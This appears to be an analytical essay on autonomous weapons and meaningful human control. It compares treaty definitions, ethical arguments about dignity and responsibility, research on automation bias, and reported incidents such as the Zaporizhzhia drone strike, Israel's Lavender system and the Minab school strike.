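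In the third attack, a ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles while a supervisor watches. In the fourth, software draws up a list of targets, and a person approves each one before a crew attacks it. That software is a decision-support system, so the attack involves no autonomous weapon. The first table describes the four attacks by the six measures.

| | Locked-on drone | Searching drone | Ship's gun | Machine-made list |
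|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from last decision to strike | 72 seconds | Up to 2 hours | As long as the gun has been on | Minutes to days |
| Area searched | None | 100 sq km | The sky and sea near the ship | None by the weapon |
| Strikes per decision | 1 | 1 per drone, but one officer may launch many | Many | 1 |
| Person saw this target | Yes | No | Only briefly, on a screen | Perhaps only as an entry on a list |
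| Target profile | None needed | Military trucks | Fast incoming objects | Whatever patterns the software uses |
| Somebody can stop it | If the radio link holds | If the radio link holds | Yes, with very little time | Yes, until the crew fires |

None of these writers ruled on exactly these cases. The second table applies their wording to them.

| | Locked-on drone | Searching drone | Ship's gun | Machine-made list |
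|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Passes | Probably fails, because nobody judged this target | Could pass, with tight limits on place and duration | Passes if the person knows why each target is listed |
| ICRAC's 2014 standards | Fails if nobody can abort | Fails | Fails, for lack of time to deliberate | Passes only with full awareness and enough time |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Depends on what the commander knows | Passes | Passes if the decision is informed |
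| Sharkey | Level 1 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 2 or 3 |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Passes | Fails | Passes as an exception | Passes if the person chooses; bare approval needs an exception |
| Crootof | Existing law decides | Existing law decides | Existing law decides; rejects a ban that endangers the crew | Existing law decides |
| Human Rights Watch | Passes | Depends on agreed limits; a version that targets people fails | Could pass, within agreed limits | The general duty of control applies |

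The sharpest disagreement is over the searching drone. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject it everywhere, because no person chooses or approves the truck it attacks. Horowitz and Scharre's definition might allow it over an empty desert, where a commander can be confident that any military truck belongs to the enemy and has no civilians near it. Under Human Rights Watch's approach, the answer would depend on the limits on area and duration that negotiators agreed.

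A rule requiring a person to have seen the particular target would allow the locked-on drone and forbid the searching one, which is what most advocates of a treaty want. But it would probably also forbid the ship's gun. Negotiators could fix this with an exception for weapons whose profiles cover only incoming munitions, which would bring the rule close to Amoroso and Tamburrini's model. The exception would have to deal with the ship version of Phalanx, which can also fire at small boats.

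The locked-on drone is less disputed. If jamming cuts the link ten seconds after the operator locks on, nobody can stop the attack during the last 62 seconds. Such an attack fails ICRAC's 2014 standards but would pass O'Connell's time-based test and probably everyone else's tests.

The machine-made list does well on the measures that are easiest to count, because a person makes one decision for each strike and the crew can still hold fire. But an officer who approves fifty entries in an hour may understand less about each one than the officer who sent a drone after a truck. Article 36, ICRAC, and Horowitz and Scharre all try to address this by requiring information or thought, which an outsider can't easily measure.

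### The strike on a petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone approaching a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, crashed into a wall and killed three civilians. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, cites drone experts and Ukrainian officials who said that people programmed the drone to fly to that station and that its software chose the exact target once it was close. They said the target was most likely propane tanks, which the software had been trained to recognise.

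Much of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war. Investigators found no antennas on the drones they examined, which suggests nobody was steering them, but a drone that flies to preset coordinates does not need a pilot either. The American company Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two similar drones each carried one of its small commercial computers. The drones could therefore run recognition software, but this does not show that they chose their own targets. The best evidence is the unencrypted module from the July attack, which officials say contained images of terrain for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone was to attack. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

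The strike falls between the locked-on drone and the searching one, because people chose the place and software chose the object. The drone was to attack something at a single petrol station, and one decision led to one strike, so a treaty that limited only the area and the number of strikes could have allowed it. The drone does worse on the other measures because, by this account, no person picked out the tanks, and without an antenna nobody could have called it off. It would be at level 5 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, a level they rule out.

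The text that the CCW's experts adopted in September might not cover this drone. A government could argue that the text's exception for specific targets applies because the planners themselves had identified the petrol station. Others could reply that the planners had identified only a location. A treaty with such an exception would need to define how precisely a person must specify the target.

More human control might not have saved the three people. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its trial drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. If that is true, a pilot watching through the camera might have carried out the same attack. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilian objects. The Red Cross limit, which allows attacks only on objects that are military by nature, would also have ruled out this attack, even if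 Russia had claimed that the Ukrainian army used the fuel.

The drone also hit a wall instead of the tanks, so the deaths may have had more to do with poor navigation than with the choice of target. A rule about who chooses targets does not address poor navigation, but Article 36's 2016 definition does, because it requires technology that is reliable and designed to fail safely.

### Whether any line would be arbitrary or vague

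Opponents can object that any line between these cases would be arbitrary or vague. If a treaty allowed a drone to search for twenty minutes, one more minute would make no important difference. If it avoided numbers and required "meaningful" control, each government could decide for itself what that meant. Crootof quotes the chair's report from a 2015 CCW expert meeting, where several states called the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear". She imagines three states that all endorse meaningful human control. One requires a person to approve every action, another requires only that a person can veto, and the third considers the original programming sufficient.

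Defining "control" precisely might not solve the problem. Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, argues that people will still use the word in its many other senses. He gives the example of two old road traffic treaties that require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. Governments disagreed about whether these treaties allowed automated driving, so they amended one to count drivers as in control if they can override the automated system or switch it off. Systems that meet international vehicle regulations do not have to allow even that. When an engineers' standards body defined levels of driving automation, it avoided the word "control" and listed what the driver and the system each do at every level. A weapons treaty could likewise list what the human and the weapon each do, and Sharkey's scale is a start.

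The usual reply to the charge of vagueness is that the laws of war already depend on similarly vague words. Attackers may not cause "excessive" harm to civilians, and must take "feasible" precautions. Article 36 wrote in 2013 that no one can explain where acceptable harm becomes excessive, so a person has to make a moral judgement. Governments have kept the rule against excessive harm anyway. Crootof adds that the general bans on indiscriminate weapons and weapons that cause needless suffering are just as imprecise. They settle the extreme cases and allow honest disagreement about the rest. She thinks vagueness can even help at first, because states often accept a principle before they agree on its details.

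This is a good argument that a vague rule can be law, but it does not show that such a rule would change what armies do. Campaigners once argued that the ban on indiscriminate weapons already covered anti-personnel mines. As Crootof recounts, the United States replied that self-deactivating mines were not inherently unlawful. The 1997 landmine treaty settled the question for its members by defining the mines it banned.

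A treaty on autonomous weapons could combine a general duty of human control with a few fixed limits, such as how long a weapon may search over land. The exact figures would be somewhat arbitrary, as is the rule in the cluster munitions convention that submunitions must weigh more than four kilograms to qualify for the exemption. A submunition of 3.9 kilograms is hardly more dangerous than one of 4.1, but a fixed limit lets manufacturers tell whether a weapon meets the requirement.

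## Whether a human decision matters if machines kill fewer civilians

A treaty that keeps people close to decisions to kill could lead to more civilian deaths if Arkin is right that machines may come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Suppose an army is planning a set of lawful operations that would kill ten civilians if human crews carried them out and five if autonomous weapons did. Either way, the army would destroy the same targets and kill the same enemy soldiers.

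Nobody has measured anything like these numbers, but they are useful because they remove the most common objection, that machines make too many mistakes. Anyone with no other objection should want this army to use autonomous weapons. Asaro believes people have a duty not to hand the decision to a machine, so he would still want a person to decide, and he needs a reason good enough to justify five more deaths.

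Philosophers have offered two main reasons why a human decision would matter even if machines killed fewer civilians. One is that a machine's choice of victim disrespects the person it kills. The other is that a wrongful killing by a machine may leave nobody to blame.

### Respect for the person killed

Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who had called for moratoria in 2013, made the argument from dignity in a 2016 essay. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, quotes it in order to reject it in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Heyns held that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person. The argument has roughly this form:

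1. Killing is so serious that somebody must consider afresh, in each case, whether to do it.
2. Only a being that has a moral sense, and can itself die, is able to consider this properly.
3. An autonomous weapon has no moral sense and no life to lose, and nobody else considers the particular person it attacks.
4. The weapon therefore treats that person as an object, which is wrong however few people it kills.

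Heyns had been less firm in his 2013 report to the UN. Heller points out that Heyns accepted then that states might be obliged to use robots if robots could obey the laws of war better than people.

Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who co-founded ICRAC, argued more fully in 2016 that somebody must consider the victim. He started from Thomas Nagel's view that anything we intentionally do to people, even in war, must be aimed at them as persons. A soldier who fires on an enemy has at least acknowledged that the enemy might have had a right not to be attacked, and has judged that this right does not apply. If a machine picks the target, nobody has acknowledged that the person might have such a right.

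Sparrow then raised an objection to his own argument. A weapon is not a moral agent, so perhaps it is only a tool that an officer uses to kill. The relationship that matters would then be between the officer and the people who die, and an officer can respect people without knowing who they are. Someone who launches a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away seldom knows who is inside.

Sparrow instead based his argument on what using such a weapon expresses. The laws of war forbid soldiers to mutilate enemy corpses, although the dead cannot suffer, because mutilation shows contempt for the enemy's humanity. Convention partly determines what counts as mutilation. Sparrow cited a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill, and concluded that sending a robot to kill also shows contempt. He admitted that relying on convention makes the case weaker than many critics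 would like, but thought it strong enough to justify a treaty.

But conventions change. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, philosophers who defend autonomous weapons, expect revulsion to fade as robots become ordinary, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout tills. They note that armies long ago stopped regarding artillery as a disrespectful way to kill. Sparrow drew a comparison with the campaign against chemical weapons, in which moral argument ended in a prohibition. Nobody can be sure which precedent autonomous weapons will follow, and a treaty might itself affect the outcome.

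The argument from respect has an awkward result in the ten-and-five case. The weapons target enemy soldiers, who die either way. Treating those soldiers with respect results in the deaths of five civilians who would otherwise have lived. Sparrow would say that an attacker also owes respect to bystanders, because weighing the harm to them is a way of acknowledging them. But it would be strange to tell a civilian that, out of respect for her, the army had chosen the method twice as likely to kill her.

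### An artillery shell and a landmine

Armies have long killed people whom nobody saw. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus compares an autonomous weapon with a mortar. When a mortar crew fires at enemy positions, which soldier dies depends on who happens to be standing where the shell lands. When an officer sends an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers, which one dies depends partly on its software. In both cases a person has decided to kill enemy soldiers, and the one who dies happened to be where the weapon struck. If the mortar does not violate that soldier's dignity, it is hard to see why the autonomous weapon does. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, also disputes the distinction between autonomous weapons and those that armies already accept.

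Heller also points out that infantry fire into places where they only suspect an enemy is hiding, to make the enemy move or shoot back. Heller's other example is the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, which goes after any submarine within its range. A rule requiring someone to consider each victim would prohibit much of modern warfare along with autonomous weapons.

Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply to Heller that soldiers who fire blindly into a wood still understand what it means to kill someone, and a machine does not. They add that a torpedo searches for a much narrower class of target than the AI systems that worry critics. They are right about understanding, but a shell lacks it too. The gun crew has that understanding, and the officer who launches an autonomous weapon can have it as well. But the officer may not know what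 the situation is when the weapon strikes.

The landmine, which some classifications count as an autonomous weapon, illustrates this difference. In *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, Leveringhaus suggests that newer autonomous weapons may differ from mines because they gather and analyse information about their surroundings before acting. That could make them far more selective than a mine, which cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

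Some autonomous weapons could be more like mines than shells, because they could strike long after a person made the judgement behind the strike. A gun crew's judgement about a place is a minute or two old when the shell lands. The soldier who buried a mine may have made that judgement years earlier, before farmers returned to the field. Leveringhaus worries that an autonomous submarine or robot that nobody could switch off after a war would be more dangerous than leftover mines, because it would still be ready to fight.

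A more modest version of the dignity argument would require a person to have judged that killing was justified in that place at about that time. Artillery usually meets this requirement, but a landmine does not. An autonomous weapon meets it on a ten-minute flight over a plain that an officer has just surveyed, but not on a day-long search. This version is more plausible than Heyns's and close to O'Connell's rule about timing. It supports limiting how long and how far a weapon may search, but not forbidding machines from picking individual targets.

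### When nobody is to blame

Sparrow's earlier argument, in *Killer Robots* (2007), concerns the responsibility gap, a wrongful killing for which no person can fairly be held responsible. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If a pilot did this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Simpson and Müller set out Sparrow's reasoning about who could take the pilot's place:

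1. An army may fight only in ways that leave somebody responsible for wrongful killings.
2. The designers are not responsible, because they built the weapon to learn from experience and act in ways they can neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the weapon departed from the order, as a disobedient soldier might.
4. The machine is not responsible, because punishing it would be meaningless. If it ever became complex enough to suffer from punishment, its life would have moral value too, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would save nothing.
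5. So an army may not use weapons that are likely to kill in this way.

The step about the commander is the weakest. Sparrow compared such machines with child soldiers, who are too independent for others to answer for them but not independent enough to answer for themselves. Simpson and Müller think the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from Uganda, abducted children and armed them, and nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the people they killed. Similarly, an adult who hands a learner driver the car keys and walks away is negligent, even if the learner can almost drive. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it may behave unpredictably imposes a risk on everyone in its path and has to answer for it.

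Leveringhaus makes the same point and adds that states can pay compensation for harm even when no official ordered it. The United States compensated the families of Afghan civilians whom Staff Sergeant Robert Bales shot after leaving his base without permission. Leveringhaus also doubts the argument's premise. Many philosophers think a killing in war is permissible because of what the target is doing, such as taking part in an unjust attack. On that view, a killing may be permissible even if nobody could be held responsible.

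These replies deal well with reckless commanders. A harder case is Crootof's well-trained operator, whose well-tested weapon does something terrible anyway. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for such deaths, and compare them with deaths from a bridge collapse. Engineers build a bridge to an agreed standard of reliability, called its "tolerance level". A builder who used too much sand in the concrete is to blame for a collapse, as is a driver who took a seven-tonne lorry over a bridge marked for five. But if the bridge met a sensible standard and a flood expected once in 300 years destroyed it, nobody is at fault. For an autonomous weapon, governments would have to set the standard, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions it assumed.

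In the ten-and-five case the operations are lawful, so courts would probably have nobody to convict for the ten deaths either. Sparrow's argument gives little reason to prefer ten blameless deaths to five. It would be stronger if some of the ten were murders, because courts can punish a murderer and perhaps deter others, but they cannot deter software. Engineers who find a fault in the software can, however, correct it in every weapon of that type.

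Like part of O'Connell's case, the argument assumes a weapon that keeps learning in use. An officer who sends a weapon with frozen software to a small area for a short time can foresee much more of what it will do, and has less of an excuse. The gap grows with the weapon's freedom, so the argument is stronger against long searches by unpredictable weapons than against all autonomous weapons.

### Sharing out the risk

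Fewer deaths are better, but a policy that saves lives can still be unfair. Simpson and Müller take this objection seriously because they do not think the total number of deaths settles what is right. An army that replaces its soldiers with robots removes the danger to its own side but exposes civilians on the other side to a new kind of danger, which they never agreed to.

They test the objection with an example from the philosopher James Lenman and add a policy of their own. In the example, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, and a government can choose between several ways of reducing that risk.

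| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Raise the risk for some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Help everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

The third policy saves more lives than the second, but does so by making a million people five times as likely to die as before. Most people would find that objectionable. The fourth is unequal too, yet everybody is safer than if the government had done nothing. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons would resemble the fourth policy if they put civilians in less danger than an all-human army does. Soldiers would gain most, but civilians would also be safer. The weapons must also be as safe for civilians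 as technology allows. If they were more dangerous to civilians than soldiers are, it would be wrong to use them, even to protect an army's own troops.

If 10,000 civilians live where the army in the hypothetical will fight, their average risk of being killed would be 1 in 1,000 with the crews and 1 in 2,000 with the autonomous weapons. But an average can hide an unfair distribution. Suppose 1,000 of them are farm workers, and the weapons' software tends to mistake their long tools for rifles. The crews might kill one farm worker and nine other people, while the weapons might kill three farm workers and two other people. Total deaths would still fall from ten to five, but the farm workers' risk would triple, as it might under Lenman's unfair policy. By Simpson and Müller's own reasoning, the army would owe the farm workers a justification that it could not give. A government relying on their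 argument would need to know which civilians its weapons kill by mistake, as well as how many.

Sparrow also questions whether it is enough for autonomous weapons to do better than soldiers. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy soldiers cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. This is a good objection to an autonomous weapon that would foreseeably attack people unlawfully, since the laws of war require full compliance from everyone. It applies less to operations that are lawful whether the army uses soldiers or autonomous weapons.

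The ten-and-five comparison is weak because it offers only two options. An army could also keep its crews and give them software that warns them when they might hit civilians. If crews with that help would kill four civilians, the autonomous weapons would not be the safest method, and the civilians would have a good reason to object to their use. Heller thinks human involvement helps only if the machine is unreliable, because people sometimes override a machine that is right. Testing is needed to find out which method kills the fewest people, and the answer may vary with the kind of operation.

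### The chance to hold fire

Leveringhaus rejects the usual dignity and responsibility arguments, but argued in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016) that the wrong lies in replacing human agency with artificial agency. Like Shany, he values a person's freedom not to fire, which disappears once an autonomous weapon has selected its target.

By 2022 Leveringhaus had set clear limits on this argument. Enemy soldiers have no right to be spared, so an army does not wrong them by removing the chance of mercy. Mercy is still good, and an army should have a strong reason for ruling it out. Saving enough lives could be such a reason. The argument therefore raises the standard that autonomous weapons must meet without ruling them out.

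Leveringhaus does not say how many lives would be enough. Three other philosophers whom Heller quotes, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, think it matters that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, but they say a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh this. That would save 9,000 people, compared with five in the ten-and-five case. Even so, five lives seem a lot to give up for a chance of mercy that nobody takes in the hypothetical, since the crews kill the same enemy soldiers as the machines do.

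The argument also counts against some weapons that keep a person involved. A bomber pilot at 15,000 feet must still release the bomb, but never sees the people below and so has little opportunity to feel pity. A supervisor with half a second to override a gun has almost no chance to reconsider. Leveringhaus accepts that, on this view, many established weapons are more troubling than people usually assume.

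### Real soldiers and real machines

Heller objects that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is never overcome by anger or fear. Besides the scenario fulfilment that Arkin described, psychologists have found that people cling to first impressions and misjudge what others intend. Heller thinks it is very hard to train people out of these habits, and almost impossible to do so for combat.

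Heller also argues that the laws of war require less insight into other people than critics suppose. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he does not want to fight, and one who wants to surrender has to show it, for example by raising his hands. Software could learn to recognise uniforms and raised hands. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

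Schwarz, who is vice-chair of ICRAC, and Renic, who is a member, answer that Heller has idealised the machine instead. Some of his evidence comes from companies with products to sell. One product could supposedly spot weapons with nearly 95 per cent certainty, but that figure came from a promotional video, and the product was designed for places such as shopping malls and hotels.

Even a real success rate of 95 per cent could be disastrous in a town. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people there are armed fighters, and the software judges each person correctly 95 per cent of the time. It would mark 19 of the fighters as fighters, but also 49 of the 980 civilians, so nearly three-quarters of the people it marked would be civilians. A soldier with the same success rate would do just as badly. Software would have to be extremely accurate to avoid this result where civilians greatly outnumber fighters.

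Heller's reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), accepts much of this caution. He says that machines may need decades to match soldiers in close fighting in dense cities, and may never do so, but could soon outperform them in the air and at sea. In his view, a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon would have to show that the weapon complies with the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do in the same kind of fighting. He also says that training has limits for soldiers, because no exercise can give them a realistic fear of death. He says he will join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines turn out never to do better than soldiers.

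Schwarz and Renic also object to the comparison itself. They hold that the laws of war presuppose fallible human beings who can understand what killing means, so it makes no sense to judge people and machines by the same standard of effectiveness. Heller replies that no evidence could count against this position, and asks why machines that do not understand death would make war more violent. Heller has the stronger argument on the ten-and-five case, because Schwarz and Renic do not explain why a machine's lack of understanding should matter more than five lives. Their doubts about whether real weapons would produce those numbers are much harder to dismiss. The lawyer Marta Bo, whom Heller also answers, notes that reliable statistics on soldiers' targeting errors are lacking, so there would be no firm figure to compare the machines against.

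### Lawful killings that are still wrong

The hypothetical assumes that the operations are lawful. Linda Eggert, a political philosopher, warns that this does not make them morally acceptable. *Handle With Care* (2022) gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The laws of war give both armies the same permissions, so a Russian attack that kills Ukrainian civilians can be lawful if their deaths are unintended and not excessive compared with the military gain. But Eggert argues that no number of civilian deaths is morally proportionate to an unjust aim.

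There are good reasons for the law to be so permissive towards soldiers. Governments deceive some of them about the war and force others to fight. In battle, soldiers can seldom find out who deserves to be attacked, and it would be unfair to forbid them to defend their lives. A machine is never afraid, deceived or under duress. Eggert concludes that the reasons for letting soldiers kill innocent people do not apply to machines, and that an autonomous weapon could follow the laws of war perfectly and still kill wrongly on a huge scale.

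Eggert considers the objection that people launch these weapons and may be as deceived as any soldier. The objection is strong, because an officer can sincerely believe false reports about the enemy, and both sides in most wars think they are in the right, whatever weapons they use. But self-defence is a less convincing excuse for an officer who sends out a machine from a safe distance than for a soldier under fire.

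If the army in the hypothetical is fighting an unjust war, Eggert's argument implies that all the deaths are wrong, whether there are ten or five, but not that ten are preferable to five. Eggert is disputing a claim often made by governments opposed to a treaty, that compliance with existing law settles whether an autonomous weapon is acceptable. Eggert suggests stricter rules based on human rights. If these prove unattainable for now, Eggert suggests either banning autonomous attacks against people or allowing such weapons only to incapacitate them.

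A government might also start more wars if its own soldiers were not at risk. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks critics understate it, because a war expected to kill few civilians is also easier to justify to voters. If the army in the hypothetical carried out three times as many operations because they had become so easy, it would kill fifteen civilians instead of ten. Heller replies that most weapons of the past century have made war easier in the same way. Leveringhaus adds that nobody can tell how many wars a new weapon will cause, or whether those wars will be unjust.

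### Which arguments support a ban

The claim that somebody must consider each victim supports a ban in principle, because greater accuracy would not meet that requirement. Sparrow's appeal to public revulsion also supports a ban in principle, for as long as people feel that revulsion. Both arguments concern the killing of people, so they give little reason to ban guns that shoot down missiles. Anyone who relies on either argument must be willing to accept the five extra deaths, and anyone who relies on the first must also explain why artillery is acceptable.

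Objections based on poor recognition, biased data and unpredictable behaviour hold only while machines perform worse than the alternatives. They could justify a moratorium, or the testing and licensing that Simpson and Müller recommend ("Regulate; don't ban"). A government could then permit a weapon at sea long before it permitted one in a city. The worry that wars would become more frequent is also about consequences, but an army could not answer it by showing that its attacks were more accurate.

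The responsibility gap, Leveringhaus's argument and the more modest version of the dignity argument depend largely on how remote the human decision is. They support limiting how long and how far a weapon may search, and requiring a way to call it off. These restrictions might lead to few extra deaths even if the ten-and-five figures were true, because better sensors and the absence of fear would help a weapon on a ten-minute flight as much as on a day-long one. Saving civilians would conflict with keeping the human decision close only if the lower death toll depended on weapons searching for hours with nobody checking the area again.

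## Whether the person who approves a strike really decides

A treaty could require a person to approve every strike, and an army could comply without anybody thinking much about the targets. An officer with a long list, little time and software that is usually right may approve a target because it is on the list. That would satisfy the approval rule but not Asaro's principle, which calls for an informed and considered decision about the lives at stake. The clearest examples involve decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people to decide on. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover these systems.

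### Twenty seconds for each name

Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects whom the army could kill. The system scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. According to a summary in Fortune (2024), it marked about 37,000 people and was right about 90 per cent of the time.

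Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the software had chosen somebody or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer, whom Longreads (2024) quotes from the investigation, said the human role was often only a "rubber stamp". The officer spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

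At 20 seconds per name, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If one name in ten was wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who were not militants, and checking the target's sex would have caught only the women among them. Another Israeli program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted the army when marked people came home, often to their families, so a strike on a man marked by mistake could also kill his children.

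The Israeli military rejected this account. In a reply quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. The Conversation reported that the military also said analysts must examine each target independently.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an army can require an independent examination that its officers skip when they are busy. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune noted that nobody had verified their claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) nevertheless concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data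 and inexact approximations.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They believe Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, people did make a decision, but about a threshold. A commander who lowers the score needed for an attack could add thousands of people to a list without considering any of them individually. Schmitt and Thurnher might count this as a human decision made earlier than usual, but it would not meet Article 36's definition of control, which requires somebody to know why each object is a target.

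### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may trust the software too much, or may just be doing what the army expects. Psychologists call the first problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

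During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They also blame the organisation's established practice of favouring the automated settings, even though the batteries had human crews.

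Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

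The pattern suggests that a brief introduction to targeting software could make an officer trust it more than no introduction would. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so the experiment does not show how training would change a person's trust. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with no commander waiting for a decision and no lives at risk.

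Kahn and Horowitz later repeated the experiment on future officers, working with Samotin, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country study. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and Kahn and colleagues think their military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference.

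The result is mildly encouraging for efforts to train officers to use these systems well, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The cadets were volunteers from one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public had also answered at least two years earlier, when fewer people had used AI chatbots. And the median cadet finished the whole survey in 12 minutes, which is weak evidence of how a tired officer would decide several nights into a bombing campaign.

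Better software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a wary reviewer catches half of the errors, so the army strikes 50 wrong targets. An improved version gets only 20 wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches just two, so the army strikes 18. Far fewer innocent people die, even though the reviewer now contributes very little. Anyone who wants a human decision only because it prevents mistakes should welcome the change, but Asaro would say that the reviewer has given up the decision.

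Telling officers to distrust software would also create problems. According to Kahn and colleagues, in the USS Vincennes case that Arkin cites, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, and the crew overrode it. Reviewers need to know when a particular system is likely to be wrong, which is much harder to teach than general suspicion.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media said at least 168 children and 14 teachers died. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon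 had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a program not linked to the official targeting database. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that others reviewed the building several times over the following years, and nobody corrected the entry.

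The old entry then went into the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data for military planners. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets had once taken staff hours, and Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. People still reviewed the site afterwards, but they mistakenly believed it was a military facility, as the database listed it.

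People had mistaken the school for a naval base years earlier, so Maven seems to have passed on their error quickly rather than made it itself. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time (Livingstone, 2026), but poor recognition does not explain an error already in the records. Nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether Maven ranked the site higher than human planners would have.

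Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This looks like the second kind of automation error, in which people do nothing because the machine has not warned them. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Even if Palantir is right about its responsibilities, officers who believe software is checking their data have less reason to check it themselves. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that checks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

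*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a different account, which CNN heard from its sources. They said the Pentagon's targeting systems warned that some of the information was years old, but senior commanders set the warnings aside because they were in a hurry. "It was obviously old info," one source said. The two accounts are compatible if the databases carried warnings that Maven did not show to all its users, but they suggest different remedies. Training against automation bias might help staff who trusted Maven too much, but not commanders who went ahead knowing the information was old, because they were not deferring to a machine.

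The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not required but had become routine. UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

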